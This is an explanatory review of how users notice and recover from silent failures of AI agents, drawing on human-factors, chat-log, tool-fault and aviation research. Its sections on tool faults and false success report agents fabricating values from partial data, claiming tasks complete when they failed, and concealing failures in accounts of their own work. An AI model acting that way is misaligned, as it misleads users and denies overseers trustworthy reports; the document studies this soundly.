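# How users detect and recover from silent failures of conversational AI agents

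## Background: the steps from a failure to its recovery

A conversational agent is an AI system that people instruct in ordinary language and that answers or carries out tasks with tools. A tool is any other software the system can operate, such as a calendar, a payment service or a railway's booking page. Older chatbots had few tools or none, so users read their replies and took any action themselves. An agent takes several steps by itself and changes things along the way, for example by sending an email or paying for a ticket.

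Ordinary consumers now have such agents. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after a customer buys it. The dot detects the drop, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the customer approves. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that subscribers in the United States can also approve a dot's purchases through a wallet inside ChatGPT. For either a refund or a purchase, the customer may only have to tap a button once.

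### From user to supervisor

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long called this kind of work supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy's *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* defines it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's job into six functions: planning, programming the machine, monitoring it, diagnosing problems, intervening, and learning from experience.

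Professional software developers who use agents do most of these things. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that their oversight starts before the first prompt, when they choose the agent's settings and limits, and continues through joint planning and live monitoring to a final review. Casual users seem to oversee agents less. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of generative AI. One described giving an agent a prompt, doing something else, and coming back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

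People who use an agent to get a task done end up supervising it, whether or not they wanted that role. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that users must now pursue their own goal and supervise the agent at the same time. Vendors tell users to "double-check" the results, but the paper describes the means of doing so as "virtually absent". This is a sweeping claim from a position paper, since many agents do ask for approval before they pay, though approval is of limited use when the user cannot tell whether the purchase is the right one.

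### Three things called "silent"

Suppose that on Monday a woman asks her AI assistant to book a seat on Friday's morning train to Leeds. The assistant buys a ticket for Thursday and writes, "Your train to Leeds is booked." It attaches the ticket, which shows Thursday's date in small type.

People might call this failure silent for three different reasons, and studies that use the word often mean different ones.

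The system gave no explicit sign that anything was wrong. This is the meaning of "silent failure" in the strict sense, and it describes the assistant's behaviour alone. Engineers who study dependable computing draw the same line: Avizienis et al., in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, separate "signaled" from "unsignaled" failures according to whether the system detects the fault and warns its user. (Confusingly, they reserve "silent failure" for a system that delivers nothing at all. The assistant with the Thursday ticket is quite talkative.)

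Alternatively, the user may not have noticed the failure. Whether users notice can vary even when the system behaves the same way. For example, one traveller might open the attachment and spot the wrong date, while another never opens it. Users can also miss a failure that the system does signal, for example by overlooking an error message.

A user may also notice the failure and say nothing. She sees the wrong day, "Thursday", closes the chat and buys another ticket on the railway's own site. In the company's logs, her conversation looks the same as a satisfied customer's. *Feedback by Design* (2026) found that this kind of abandonment was especially common among inexperienced users of conversational agents, who did not know they could give feedback. One of them said ChatGPT "never asked me to".

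The distinction matters most when reading large studies of chat logs. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, count a failure as invisible when "the user gave no overt indication that there was a problem", whether or not the system displayed a warning. This includes users who never noticed the failure and users who noticed it but left without complaining. Their totals therefore measure unreported failures and shouldn't be read as the share of errors that users miss.

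### The argument that users will catch errors

Much of the case for letting agents act rests on the assumption that users will catch their mistakes. A user will catch a particular failure only if five things are true.

1. The failure leaves a sign that the user can perceive.
2. The user looks.
3. The user recognises the sign as an error.
4. This happens in time.
5. The user can undo the harm.

If any one of them is false, the argument fails and the harm stands.

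The Thursday ticket does leave a sign, the date on the attachment. A failure can therefore be silent, meaning that the system does not announce it, and still be perceptible. If the assistant had written only "Friday's train is booked", without attaching the ticket, the conversation would contain no sign of the failure. Any evidence would be elsewhere, perhaps in an email from the railway.

She also has to open the attachment. People do not always look at what is in front of them. For years, web browsers displayed a small lock icon on pages with an encrypted connection. In *A Framework for Reasoning About the Human in the Loop*, Cranor describes an eye-tracking study in which most users did not even try to look for it.

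The user then has to recognize the failure. A traveller who opens the ticket to check the price may not notice that the date is wrong. This is still an easy case, because she knows which day she asked for. Someone who asks an assistant whether a fare allows refunds usually does not know the answer, so a wrong answer will look to them much like a right one.

Whether she can recover in time depends on how long she takes to notice the error and how long she has to fix it. She can still change a Thursday ticket if she notices on Wednesday evening, but not if she notices on the platform on Friday morning. If the fare allows no changes, she has to notice before payment, and a confirmation screen that appears afterwards is useless. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) argues more generally that a checkpoint that comes after payment, or after a message has gone out, "records consent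 too late".

The remaining step, undoing the harm, is largely outside the traveller's control. The railway may exchange the ticket, charge a fee, or refuse. Bramwell (2026), in *Can You Get Your Money Back*, calls legal protections "murky" when an AI agent makes a bad purchase. Shi and DiFranzo reviewed 63 public documents about agent systems, mostly research papers, to see which safeguards a reader could clearly identify. Monitoring traces, the records of what an agent did, were clear in 37 documents, and recovery was clear in two. The sample was hand-picked and the count covers only what the documents disclose, so it cannot show that products lack ways to recover. It does suggest that people who write about agents have paid more attention to monitoring than to recovery.

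Breaking human performance into steps like this is standard practice elsewhere. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) argue that successful error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, on the overseer's ability to identify them, and on whether the available interventions work. The closest precedent is the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's method for estimating how often nuclear plant staff will fail at a task. It divides the task into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, with coordination added where several teams are involved. In general, failure at any one of these means failure at the task. The method treats time separately. If *Pc* is the probability that the staff fail at one of the mental or physical steps, and *Pt* is the probability that the task takes longer than the time available, then the overall probability of failure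 is 1 − (1 − *Pc*)(1 − *Pt*).

The Commission's list includes the decision to act, which the five premises leave out. A traveller can notice that her ticket is for the wrong day, have time to change it, and leave the error uncorrected because the ticket was cheap. The premises determine whether she could recover from the error, not whether she does, so a count of actual recoveries will be lower than the premises allow.

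### The chain as a product

The argument can be put as a multiplication. Writing "|" for "given that", the probability that a user recovers from a failure is

P(recovery) = P(sign) × P(looks | sign) × P(recognises | sign, looks) × P(in time | sign, looks, recognises) × P(can undo | all of these)

Here is the sum with invented numbers, chosen only to show how it behaves:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.13

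In a hypothetical set of 100 wrong tickets, 80 leave a sign that the traveller could perceive. Travellers look at the sign in 40 of those cases and recognise the error in 24. They recognise it in time in about 17 cases, and in about 13 they can still correct it. Although each step succeeds at least half the time, the whole sequence fails for about 87 of the 100 tickets.

The product can never be larger than its smallest factor, so if the factor for looking is 0.5, making every other step perfect would rescue only half the tickets. A generous refund policy also does little by itself. Raising the last factor from 0.8 to 1 lifts the result from 13 to 17 in a hundred, whereas raising the factor for looking from 0.5 to 0.9 lifts it to 24.

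The factors in the formula are hard to estimate because each is conditional on the ones before it. When experimenters tell participants to inspect a ticket for mistakes, they measure how often people recognise an error after being told to look. People who check unprompted may be more careful, more suspicious or better informed, so they may recognise errors at a different rate. Multiplying figures from different studies therefore gives a rough guide at best.

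The chain also simplifies what people do. Cranor's framework traces how a person goes from noticing a security warning to acting on it, and she cautions against treating the steps as strictly linear, since people skip some and repeat others. The traveller may get a second chance when the railway emails a reminder. If the two chances were independent and each had the same 0.13 probability of success, she would recover about 25 times in a hundred. Her actual chance is probably lower, because someone who felt no need to open the attachment is unlikely to study the reminder either, and by the time it arrives she has fewer ways to change the ticket.

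### Hits, misses, false alarms and base rates

Besides overlooking an error, users can suspect a correct ticket, cancel it, and lose the seat. Psychologists describe both mistakes using terms from signal detection, which *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies to people who oversee AI. A hit is a warning when there is a failure, a miss is a failure without a warning, and a false alarm is a warning when nothing is wrong. The warning can be a person's suspicion or a machine's alert.

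Hits and false alarms tend to rise together. A traveller who queries every booking with the railway will miss very few errors, but she will spend a lot of time querying bookings that are correct. Judging a warning feature or a user therefore requires both rates, because a warning that always goes off has a perfect hit rate.

One also needs the base rate, which is how often failures occur. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that an assistant makes 1,000 bookings and gets 20 wrong. A warning feature flags 90 percent of the wrong bookings and 5 percent of the right ones. Users then see 18 hits and 49 false alarms, so nearly three warnings in four are false. If the same feature were attached to an assistant that got 200 bookings wrong, it would produce 180 hits and 40 false alarms, and more than four warnings in five would be genuine. The share of genuine warnings rises because there are more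 wrong bookings to flag, even though the feature is no more accurate at telling wrong bookings from right ones.

The fewer errors an agent makes, the more likely any one warning is to be a false alarm, and the less often checking finds an error. At 20 wrong bookings in 1,000, a traveller opens fifty attachments, on average, for each wrong date she could find. One of the people whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed checked the system's work at first, then stopped after deciding that it was doing a good job. Stopping may be reasonable, but for the traveller that depends on how much one bad ticket costs.

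### Pilots, ship's officers and drivers

Direct evidence on how people supervise conversational agents is only a few years old, but research on cockpits, ships' bridges and cars goes back decades. It concerns a similar situation, in which a person watches a machine that nearly always works and must step in when it does not. "Ironies of Automation" (Bainbridge, 1983), which came out of that research, describes how automation erodes the skills needed to step in. Experimenters in this field could also plant a failure at a known moment and time the response, which is difficult to do with chat logs.

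One weakness of the comparison is training. Gaube and colleagues argue that oversight does not arise incidentally, and that organisations must assign people to it and train them for it. Airlines do this with pilots, but ordinary users of conversational agents get no such training. Drivers are more like these users, since few have been taught to supervise a car that steers itself.

The other weakness is more serious. A pilot who doubts the autopilot can look at an altimeter, and a driver can look through the windscreen, but a chat user often has only text written by the system that failed. Shi and DiFranzo point out that the system that acted may also produce the explanation, validation and statement of confidence that justify its action. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave misleading accounts of their own behaviour, including reports that concealed failures.

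Instruments mislead people too. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, an indicator showed a critical valve as closed when it was stuck open. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth uses this example to qualify the picture of the control room as reliable. He argues that expert supervisors know instruments can be wrong, and that this knowledge helps prevent disasters. A traveller can learn this too, and unlike a pilot, she may have days to check the railway's own website. But she has to think of checking, and a message telling her that the train is booked gives her no reason to.

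## How conversational agents fail without a visible sign

The message "Your train to Leeds is booked" reads the same whether the assistant bought the right ticket, the wrong ticket or none at all. The user needs other evidence to catch a mistake, and what that evidence might be depends on how the failure happened.

### Failures in conversation

The simplest case is a confident wrong answer. An assistant might tell a rail traveller that she can cancel free of charge when her fare allows no refunds, and the only sign of the error would be in the railway's conditions. A detailed answer is no safer to trust. Potts and Sudhof found that chatbots very often support invented facts with real-sounding sources and precise details.

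An assistant can also answer a question that the user did not ask. For example, a user asks for the cheapest way to get to Leeds on Friday, and the assistant lists the cheapest trains. Every price is correct, but a coach would have cost half as much. This failure leaves a sign on the screen, because her question is just above the reply, but she has little reason to compare the two when the list of trains looks competent.

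A user may be unable to tell that a voice assistant has misheard her. In *Classification of Failures in the Perception of Conversational Agents*, Aftab, Shah and Habli (2021) examined how a voice assistant could fail when calculating insulin doses for women with diabetes in pregnancy. In one scenario, the assistant asks for the patient's weight in pounds, she says 160, and it registers 116. The formula divides the weight by 2.2 to get kilograms and multiplies by 0.9, so the assistant announces 47.45 units instead of 65.45. She can hear the wrong weight if the assistant reads out its calculation, but if it gives only the dose, she has to know roughly what her dose should be to notice the error.

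The researchers constructed these scenarios before building the assistant, so they give no rate for such errors, though Bickmore (2021) refers to several studies of the safety risks when people act on medical information from assistants like Siri and Alexa without consulting a professional. By contrast, the failure in one scenario is visible. When the patient asks how to inject insulin, which is outside the assistant's range, it replies "Sorry, I do not understand," and she knows at once that she must ask someone else.

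The company that runs a voice service may be no better able than the caller to notice a failure. *Your Voice Agent Trusts Every Transcription Error as Fact* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, explains that speech recognition software produces a best guess, which the language model receives as plain text with no sign of uncertainty. The log shows the audio, the transcript and the reply, but no error. Unlike people who type, callers can't check the text for mistakes before the model receives it.

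### Counting failures in chat logs

To find out how common failures are in ordinary use, Potts and Sudhof randomly sampled 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of exchanges with ChatGPT. They first removed immediate refusals, sexually explicit requests and attempts to trick the model into breaking its rules. WildChat's users received free access in return for letting researchers publish their conversations without identifying details. The conversations date from April 2023 to May 2024, when ChatGPT ran mainly on GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4.

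Language models annotated the conversations in two stages. In the first, three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4) tagged each conversation turn by turn from a list of 63 signals, such as a factual error by the assistant or a correction by the user. In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 read only a summary of those tags and decided whether there had been a failure, whether the user had reacted, and which of several patterns the failure fitted.

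Opus found a failure in 62,557 conversations, or 63 percent. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79 percent of those and reacted in 12 percent. The remaining 9 percent contained some failures that the user reacted to and some that the user didn't.

Potts and Sudhof sorted the unreported failures into eight "archetypes", and one conversation can show several. The most common is the walkaway, in which the user stops writing with the request unresolved. The next most common are the silent mismatch, in which the assistant competently serves a goal the user did not have, and the confidence trap, in which it gives a wrong answer with complete certainty and the user accepts it. Each of these three was more common than all the visible failures combined.

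Most of the rarer archetypes need a longer conversation to develop. In the drift, replies wander away from what the user wanted. In the death spiral, the assistant keeps giving nearly the same output despite corrections. In the contradiction unravel, it reverses an earlier statement without acknowledging the change, and in the partial recovery, it corrects only some of the problem. A leftover category, the mystery failure, contained only ten conversations.

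The 63 percent figure is best read as a rough estimate. Potts and Sudhof support it by citing the agreement between annotators. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 gave the same failure label 94 percent of the time when each worked from the summaries, compared with 86 percent when they read the conversations directly. But both models read the same summary, which explains some of that agreement. The 94 percent also measures only how consistently they interpret the tags, not whether the tags are right. The models agreed only moderately on whether a reply contained a factual error at all (a Cohen's kappa of 0.49, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

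The 79 percent figure has a different problem because it counts unreported failures, whether or not the user noticed them. The instructions to the annotating model blurred the difference between unreported and unnoticed failures by describing a user who leaves with "a false sense of success". The most common archetype, the walkaway, is defined by the user's silence.

In 63 percent of the sampled conversations, the user also wrote only one message and left after the reply, so there was no later turn in which to complain. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at conversations with several turns, the share of failures that were invisible fell from 79 to 50 percent. Even in those conversations, a user may notice a mistake and move on to the next question without mentioning it. The 79 percent figure is therefore closer to an upper limit on unnoticed failures than to an estimate of them. It is more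 useful to companies, because a firm that searches its logs for complaints and corrections will miss most failures.

Users reacted most readily in software development, where visible failures were more over-represented than in any other common domain. Potts and Sudhof suggest that programmers can verify the results and are inclined to object. A crash is also hard to overlook, whereas someone who needs a translation may not notice that it is subtly wrong.

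ChatGPT has changed a lot since 2024, so Potts and Sudhof reran part of the study. They gave the original requests from 2,000 of the single-message conversations to GPT-5.4, GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Failures fell from 41.7 percent of the old replies to under 10 percent of the new ones. The vast majority of the remaining failures were still invisible. Potts and Sudhof take this as evidence that the problem persists as models improve.

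The drop in failures matters, though it may be somewhat overstated. Potts and Sudhof trusted their annotator partly because it was far more capable than the models it was assessing, and that advantage disappears when Opus 4.6 grades its own answers. The finding that failures remained invisible is much weaker evidence. No user read the new replies, so nobody could have objected to them, and almost any failure would look invisible in such a simulation.

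### When a tool returns bad data

An agent can also pass on errors from the tools it uses. A timetable service might time out and return an error message, or it might return last month's timetable, correctly formatted. In the second case, the agent would have to work out from the content that something was wrong.

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how much the error message matters by testing agents on 24 multi-step tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking, share trading and a file system. Software between the agent and its tools introduced one fault per trial. Three kinds of fault came with an explicit error: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the call succeeded but the tool returned an altered value of the right type, such as a number that was off by 20 to 60 percent or a list with one item missing. The experiment compared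 three pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and the thinking and standard versions of Qwen3. Another model, which was not told whether a fault had occurred, classified whether the agent's next words treated the result as a problem.

Agents reported a problem in 91.3 percent of trials with an error message and 58.8 percent of trials without one. Reporting rates for the three faults with error messages were within a point of each other, although the faults called for different responses. The agents also reported problems in 26.8 percent of trials where the tool call had succeeded. This false alarm rate means they were worse at detecting corrupt data than the 58.8 percent hit rate alone suggests.

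The corrupt values did little damage to the simulated records. After such a fault, 60.4 percent of runs ended in the same state as a fault-free run by the same model, compared with 63.3 percent when both runs were fault-free. Kraishan points out that a wrong value the agent reads can still change what it reports without changing what it does. For example, the railway's database may be correct even though the agent gave the traveller the wrong departure time.

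Telling the agent to check its results did not improve detection of corrupt values in Kraishan's test. Kraishan added a line to the prompt asking the two Claude versions to check briefly, after every call, whether the result was what they expected. Detection went from 60.6 to 59.6 percent. The test covered only one instruction and one family of models, so a better instruction might work.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) examined what reaches the user when an agent misses a fault. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving real files, databases and a local web server, set up faults in 2,100 runs, and graded the final answers against known correct ones. They counted an answer as an honest failure if it reported that the data was unavailable or gave no result, and as a fabrication if it asserted a wrong or unsupported value.

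Runs ended in a fabrication 5.5 percent of the time with DeepSeek-V4, 18.7 percent with Llama-3.1-70B, 19.0 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 25.9 percent with Llama-3.1-8B. The kind of fault mattered even more than the model. When the agent lacked permission to open a file, 78.1 percent of runs ended in an honest failure. When the tool returned only part of the data, 38.3 percent ended in a fabrication. In one case, a truncated read returned half the rows of a sales table, and the agent added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000. The correct total was $48,750.

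In one case, an agent correctly summed the rows it had, which were only some of them, but presented the result as the total for "all rows". "Fabrication" is a harsh word for this mistake, but a user who saw only the answer would find nothing odd in it.

Kaynar and colleagues found that when a call kept visibly failing, agents that retried it less fabricated more often. Those that retried at most once fabricated in 20.7 percent of runs, compared with 7.0 percent for those that retried three or more times. When a call returned partial or malformed data, agents repeated it at most once in 91 percent of the runs where the fault took effect. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion: the agent accepts the bad data when it first receives it and bases its answer on it.

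One experiment tested this explanation by varying only what the tool returned, while keeping the task and the point of failure the same. Agents fabricated information in 35.2 percent of runs when the tool returned misleading partial data, and in 16.0 percent when it returned an explicit denial. This is good evidence that the content of the response matters, but the explanation fits some models better than others. The rates were 25 and 0 percent for DeepSeek-V4, but 37 and 33 percent for the small Llama model, which often made things up even when the tool had plainly refused.

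Instructing the agent never to invent values helped with explicit errors but not with partial data, where the fabrication rate went from 38 to 40 percent. An agent that has not detected a gap in its data has no cue to follow the instruction.

It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. Kaynar and colleagues found that fabrication rose from 17.3 to 25.6 percent when they stopped agents from writing out their reasoning before acting. In Kraishan's experiment, however, the reasoning versions of models flagged faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the versions without reasoning. The first study removed a step from the same agent, while the second compared separately trained versions. Together, the results give users no good reason to assume that a "thinking" model will catch its tools' mistakes.

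### False success

Sometimes the tools work well enough but the agent's report is wrong. Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* opens with a guest who asks a travel agent program for a hotel room away from the lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and says it has added the request, but the field for special requests is still empty. The guest finds out at check-in.

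ThinkingBox tests agents by checking the records they leave behind rather than their own accounts of what they did. Microsoft ran each of 12 models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks. The best model, GPT-5.4, succeeded in 65 percent of attempts but completed only 128 tasks all 20 times. A customer whose last request went through therefore can't infer much about the next one. On average, 77.5 percent of failures followed a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent did not recover. Microsoft's categories describe where the work broke down, but not what the agent then told the customer.

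In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) counted how often agents claim success in conversations that failed. Of nearly 10,000 simulated customer-service conversations with eight models, 1,730 ended in failure according to the final state of the database. Advani sorted the closing messages of these conversations by their wording. In 616 cases, or 36 percent, the agent claimed to have completed an action, for instance by confirming a $686 refund that was not in the airline's database. In 753, the agent admitted that it could not do the task or transferred the customer, and the rest were ambiguous. A hand check of 200 cases agreed with the sorting 91.5 percent of the time.

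The method is limited because it combines the wording of the message with a pass or fail for the whole task, so it may also flag agents that did the wrong thing and described it accurately. For example, it would probably flag an agent that says "Your train to Leeds is booked" and attaches a Thursday ticket when the customer wanted another day. The customer may not care whether the agent booked the wrong ticket or no ticket at all, but the wrong ticket has a date the customer can check.

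The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model. It was 13 percent for GPT-5.2, roughly 30 to 35 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, whose written reasoning tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked rather than checks of whether it had. The share also varied by setting. It was nearly half in airline and retail tasks, where only the agent could change the records, and 3 percent in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the results independently. Advani cautions that a single domain with 15 such cases cannot establish the cause, but the difference is consistent with false claims going uncorrected more often when only the agent can check the results.

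Advani then turned to AppWorld, a test in which agents operate personal apps for email, payments and music and record "success" or "fail" in a database. The agents recorded "success" in 76 percent of the tasks they failed. The models were older (GPT-4o, GPT-4-Turbo, LLaMA-3 and DeepSeekCoder), and Advani excluded two agent designs that always recorded "success".

The most lopsided result comes from an agent that is good at its job. Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *CURA*, a paper mainly about an external alarm for such failures, ran an agent built on the model qwen3.7-plus through 361 tasks on a desktop computer. Its average score was above the human reference. It failed to complete 71 tasks fully, and in 64 of those it claimed success. Six of the other failures ran out of steps and a content filter stopped one, so the agent never once declared that it had failed. (It was more forthcoming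 before starting: a preliminary check correctly refused 20 of 27 impossible tasks.)

In Kumar and colleagues' data, the agent claimed completion in 267 of its 290 successful runs (92 percent) and in 90 percent of its failed runs. Because these rates are so close, the claim gives a user almost no information about whether a run succeeded. Based on these figures, a user should estimate the chance of success at 80.3 percent before reading the claim, which is the agent's overall success rate, and at 80.7 percent after reading it.

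Some failed runs contained clues in the agent's working notes, such as "Wait, I've been going in circles", before the agent reported the task done. Similar remarks appeared in 59 of the 71 failures, but also in 131 of the 290 successes. In 61 of the 64 false claims of success, the agent mentioned no obstacle.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service, and report how they had done it. The models included Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5, three versions of GPT-5.6, Grok-4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Records of each run showed which files the agent had opened. The standard for counting a file as read was lenient, requiring only one distinctive line.

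Agents left at least one file unread in 67.9 percent of runs. They explicitly claimed to have covered everything in just over half of those incomplete reviews, and did not mention the gap in another 27.5 percent. The combined share ranged from 59 percent for Claude Opus 5 to 96 percent for one version of GPT-5.6. Grok-4.6 seldom made an explicit false claim and usually did not mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 percent, but their users knew that somebody still had to check the rest.

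| Study | Task | Failed or incomplete runs | With a false claim of completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani | Customer service | 1,730 | 616 (36%) |
| Advani | Personal apps | 1,879 | 1,425 (76%) |
| Kumar and colleagues | Desktop tasks | 71 | 64 (90%) |
| Smyth and colleagues | File review | 774 | 409 (53%) |

The percentages cannot be compared directly because each study defines failure differently, and all of them leave out successful runs. Smyth and colleagues also made their tasks demanding on purpose, because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The results therefore do not imply that an agent asked to summarise two documents will give a false report half the time. In every setting except Advani's telecom tasks, agents that failed often claimed to have completed the task, and this holds for strong agents as well as weak ones.

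Smyth and colleagues suggest that training may be responsible. If graders see only the final response, an agent that admits to skipping files may score lower than one that claims to have read them all. They did not test this.

### Who finds silent failures in a running system

Experimenters know the right answer in advance, but outside the laboratory someone has to discover the failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records how this happened in one personal assistant, which ran about 40 scheduled jobs and sent its owner digests and replies over WhatsApp and Discord. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while every automated indicator stayed green.

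In one of the 22 incidents, a malformed character in scraped text caused a request to fail, and a logging mistake put the error messages where the next program expected data. That program used a language model to find themes in the material, and the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after the AI company. The owner received the analysis in a routine digest, but no such crisis had occurred. Wu calls this failing "plausible" because the error did produce a message, but one that read like industry news. Four of the incidents were of this type. Most of the others had more familiar causes, such as a job that nobody had scheduled or an alert that arrived without its explanation.

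The system had 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks, yet a person found about 70 percent of the silent failures by reading the output as a user would. The clues were ordinary: a digest looked shallow, a message arrived in two pieces, or the previous day's analysis never came.

The 70 percent is weak evidence that users will catch errors, because it is a share of the incidents that someone eventually discovered and indicates little about the chance of discovering any particular failure. Wu's count excludes failures that nobody noticed and problems that the tests caught in time. The incidents also come from one system, and Wu and an AI collaborator classified them without independent reviewers.

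Wu, who read the output, was better placed than an ordinary user to notice failures. Wu had designed the assistant, knew what each digest should contain, and set aside half an hour a week to look for faults. The incidents still went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days.

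## Mode awareness: knowing what state the system is in

Suppose the traveller's assistant has one setting in which it buys tickets and another in which it only proposes them. She types "Get me on the 8:15 to Leeds", sees a reply with the right train and price, and closes her laptop. If the assistant was set only to propose tickets, she has no ticket. The assistant did what it was set to do, but she was wrong about which setting was on.

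### Modes and mode errors

A mode is a state of a system that changes what it does with the same input. Larry Tesler, a computer scientist who worked to rid word processors of modes, described it as a lasting state of the interface whose only role is "to place an interpretation on operator input". Caps Lock is the familiar example, since the same key produces "a" or "A" depending on a state that someone set earlier. (Tesler's car had a number plate that read "NO MODES".)

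The interface designer Jef Raskin added the user's attention to the definition of a mode. In *The Humane Interface*, an interface is modal for a given action if its response depends on its current state and the user's attention is not on that state. Caps Lock therefore causes no trouble for someone who has just pressed it on purpose, but it becomes a mode a minute later, when she is thinking about her sentence.

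A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode but is carried out while the system is in another. Such errors were fairly easy to catch on early computers because the mode changed only when the user changed it, the user had to do something for the error to matter, and the wrong letters appeared at once. Sarter and Woods (1993) point out in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application* that newer automation differs in all three respects. It can change mode when it reaches a target that someone programmed an hour earlier, or when a built-in safety limit takes effect. The harm may then come from the user not stepping in, because she sees no reason to. Mode awareness, the knowledge of which mode the system is in and what it will do next, therefore has to include changes that the user did not make.

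### Pilots and the flight management system

Sarter and Woods studied pilots' mode awareness on the Boeing 737-300. Its flight management system can steer the aircraft along a programmed route and gives pilots at least five ways to change altitude, each with its own rules.

Sarter and Woods began with a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking them to describe times the system had surprised them. The 135 who replied sent 28 reports of mode changes that nobody had commanded. In the most common kind, the pilot had set a rate of climb or descent. If that rate pushed the airspeed out of its target range, the system switched modes to protect the speed, and the rate of climb or descent could change dramatically. Pilots with a story to tell were probably more likely to reply, so the count doesn't indicate how often this happens. But Sarter and Woods saw the same kinds of difficulty when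 they watched ten crews in training.

Sarter and Woods then put 20 airline pilots through an hour-long simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown the aircraft in service, for about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training on it. The researchers designed the flight around situations that would reveal whether a pilot knew what the automation was doing, and asked the pilots questions during it.

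Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had trouble with routine tasks such as changing the route, but many more had trouble in less routine situations. Just before take-off, each pilot had to describe how he would abort at 40 knots. At that speed, the automatic throttle is still in control and will push the power levers forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Sixteen pilots didn't mention disconnecting it. Only five could name both of the main mode indications that the display would show during the take-off run, and only five knew at what altitude the mode for breaking off a landing becomes available.

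Later in the flight, the experimenters cut the glideslope signal, the radio beam that guides an aircraft down to the runway. The glideslope indicator and the guidance bars vanished from a display the pilots were looking at. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, though Sarter and Woods did not time them exactly. The researchers concluded that removing something from a screen is a poor way to signal a problem.

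The sample was small, with twenty volunteers in a training simulator, and many of the results are answers to questions rather than actions in an emergency. However, the questions may have made the pilots look better than they were. Sarter and Woods note elsewhere in the report that asking someone about a detail tells them it is relevant, and nobody asks such questions on an ordinary flight. The pilots also seem to have been unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this."

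Mode changes that nobody commanded are the hardest to follow because pilots don't watch the mode indicators continuously, and for long stretches of a flight they don't need to. They look when they expect a change. A pilot who presses a button knows when and where to look, but when the aircraft changes mode by itself, the pilot has to predict the change from the system's rules. A pilot who doesn't know the relevant rule won't look, and so misses a chance to learn it.

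Sarter and Woods illustrate the danger of not knowing a system's mode with the crash of an Airbus A320 at Bangalore. The pilot selected a lower altitude while the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had set before. This would normally have been an ordinary instruction, but so close to the earlier setting it put the aircraft into a mode in which the engines could go to idle and the programmed altitude limits did not apply. The crew did not discover this until ten seconds before impact.

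That crew found out late, in what appears to be the typical way. *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (Woods and Sarter, 1998) reports that crews generally discover such misunderstandings when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying straight through the altitude where it should have levelled off, rather than from the displays.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty

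Ship's officers have much more time than pilots do, but the extra time did not help the officers of the Royal Majesty. The cruise ship left Bermuda for Boston shortly after noon on 9 June 1995 and ran aground the next night with 1,509 people aboard. The fullest account is *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents.

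The autopilot steered the ship along a programmed track, using positions from a GPS receiver. About 52 minutes after departure, the cable to the GPS antenna came loose enough to interrupt the satellite signal. The signal returned briefly, then disappeared for good about 20 minutes after the first interruption. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, compass heading and speed. The estimates did not account for wind or current. A wind from the east-northeast pushed the ship sideways for the rest of the voyage, and at 10:25 p.m. on 10 June it ran onto a shoal near Nantucket Island, about 17 nautical miles from where its officers thought it was. No one was injured, but damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

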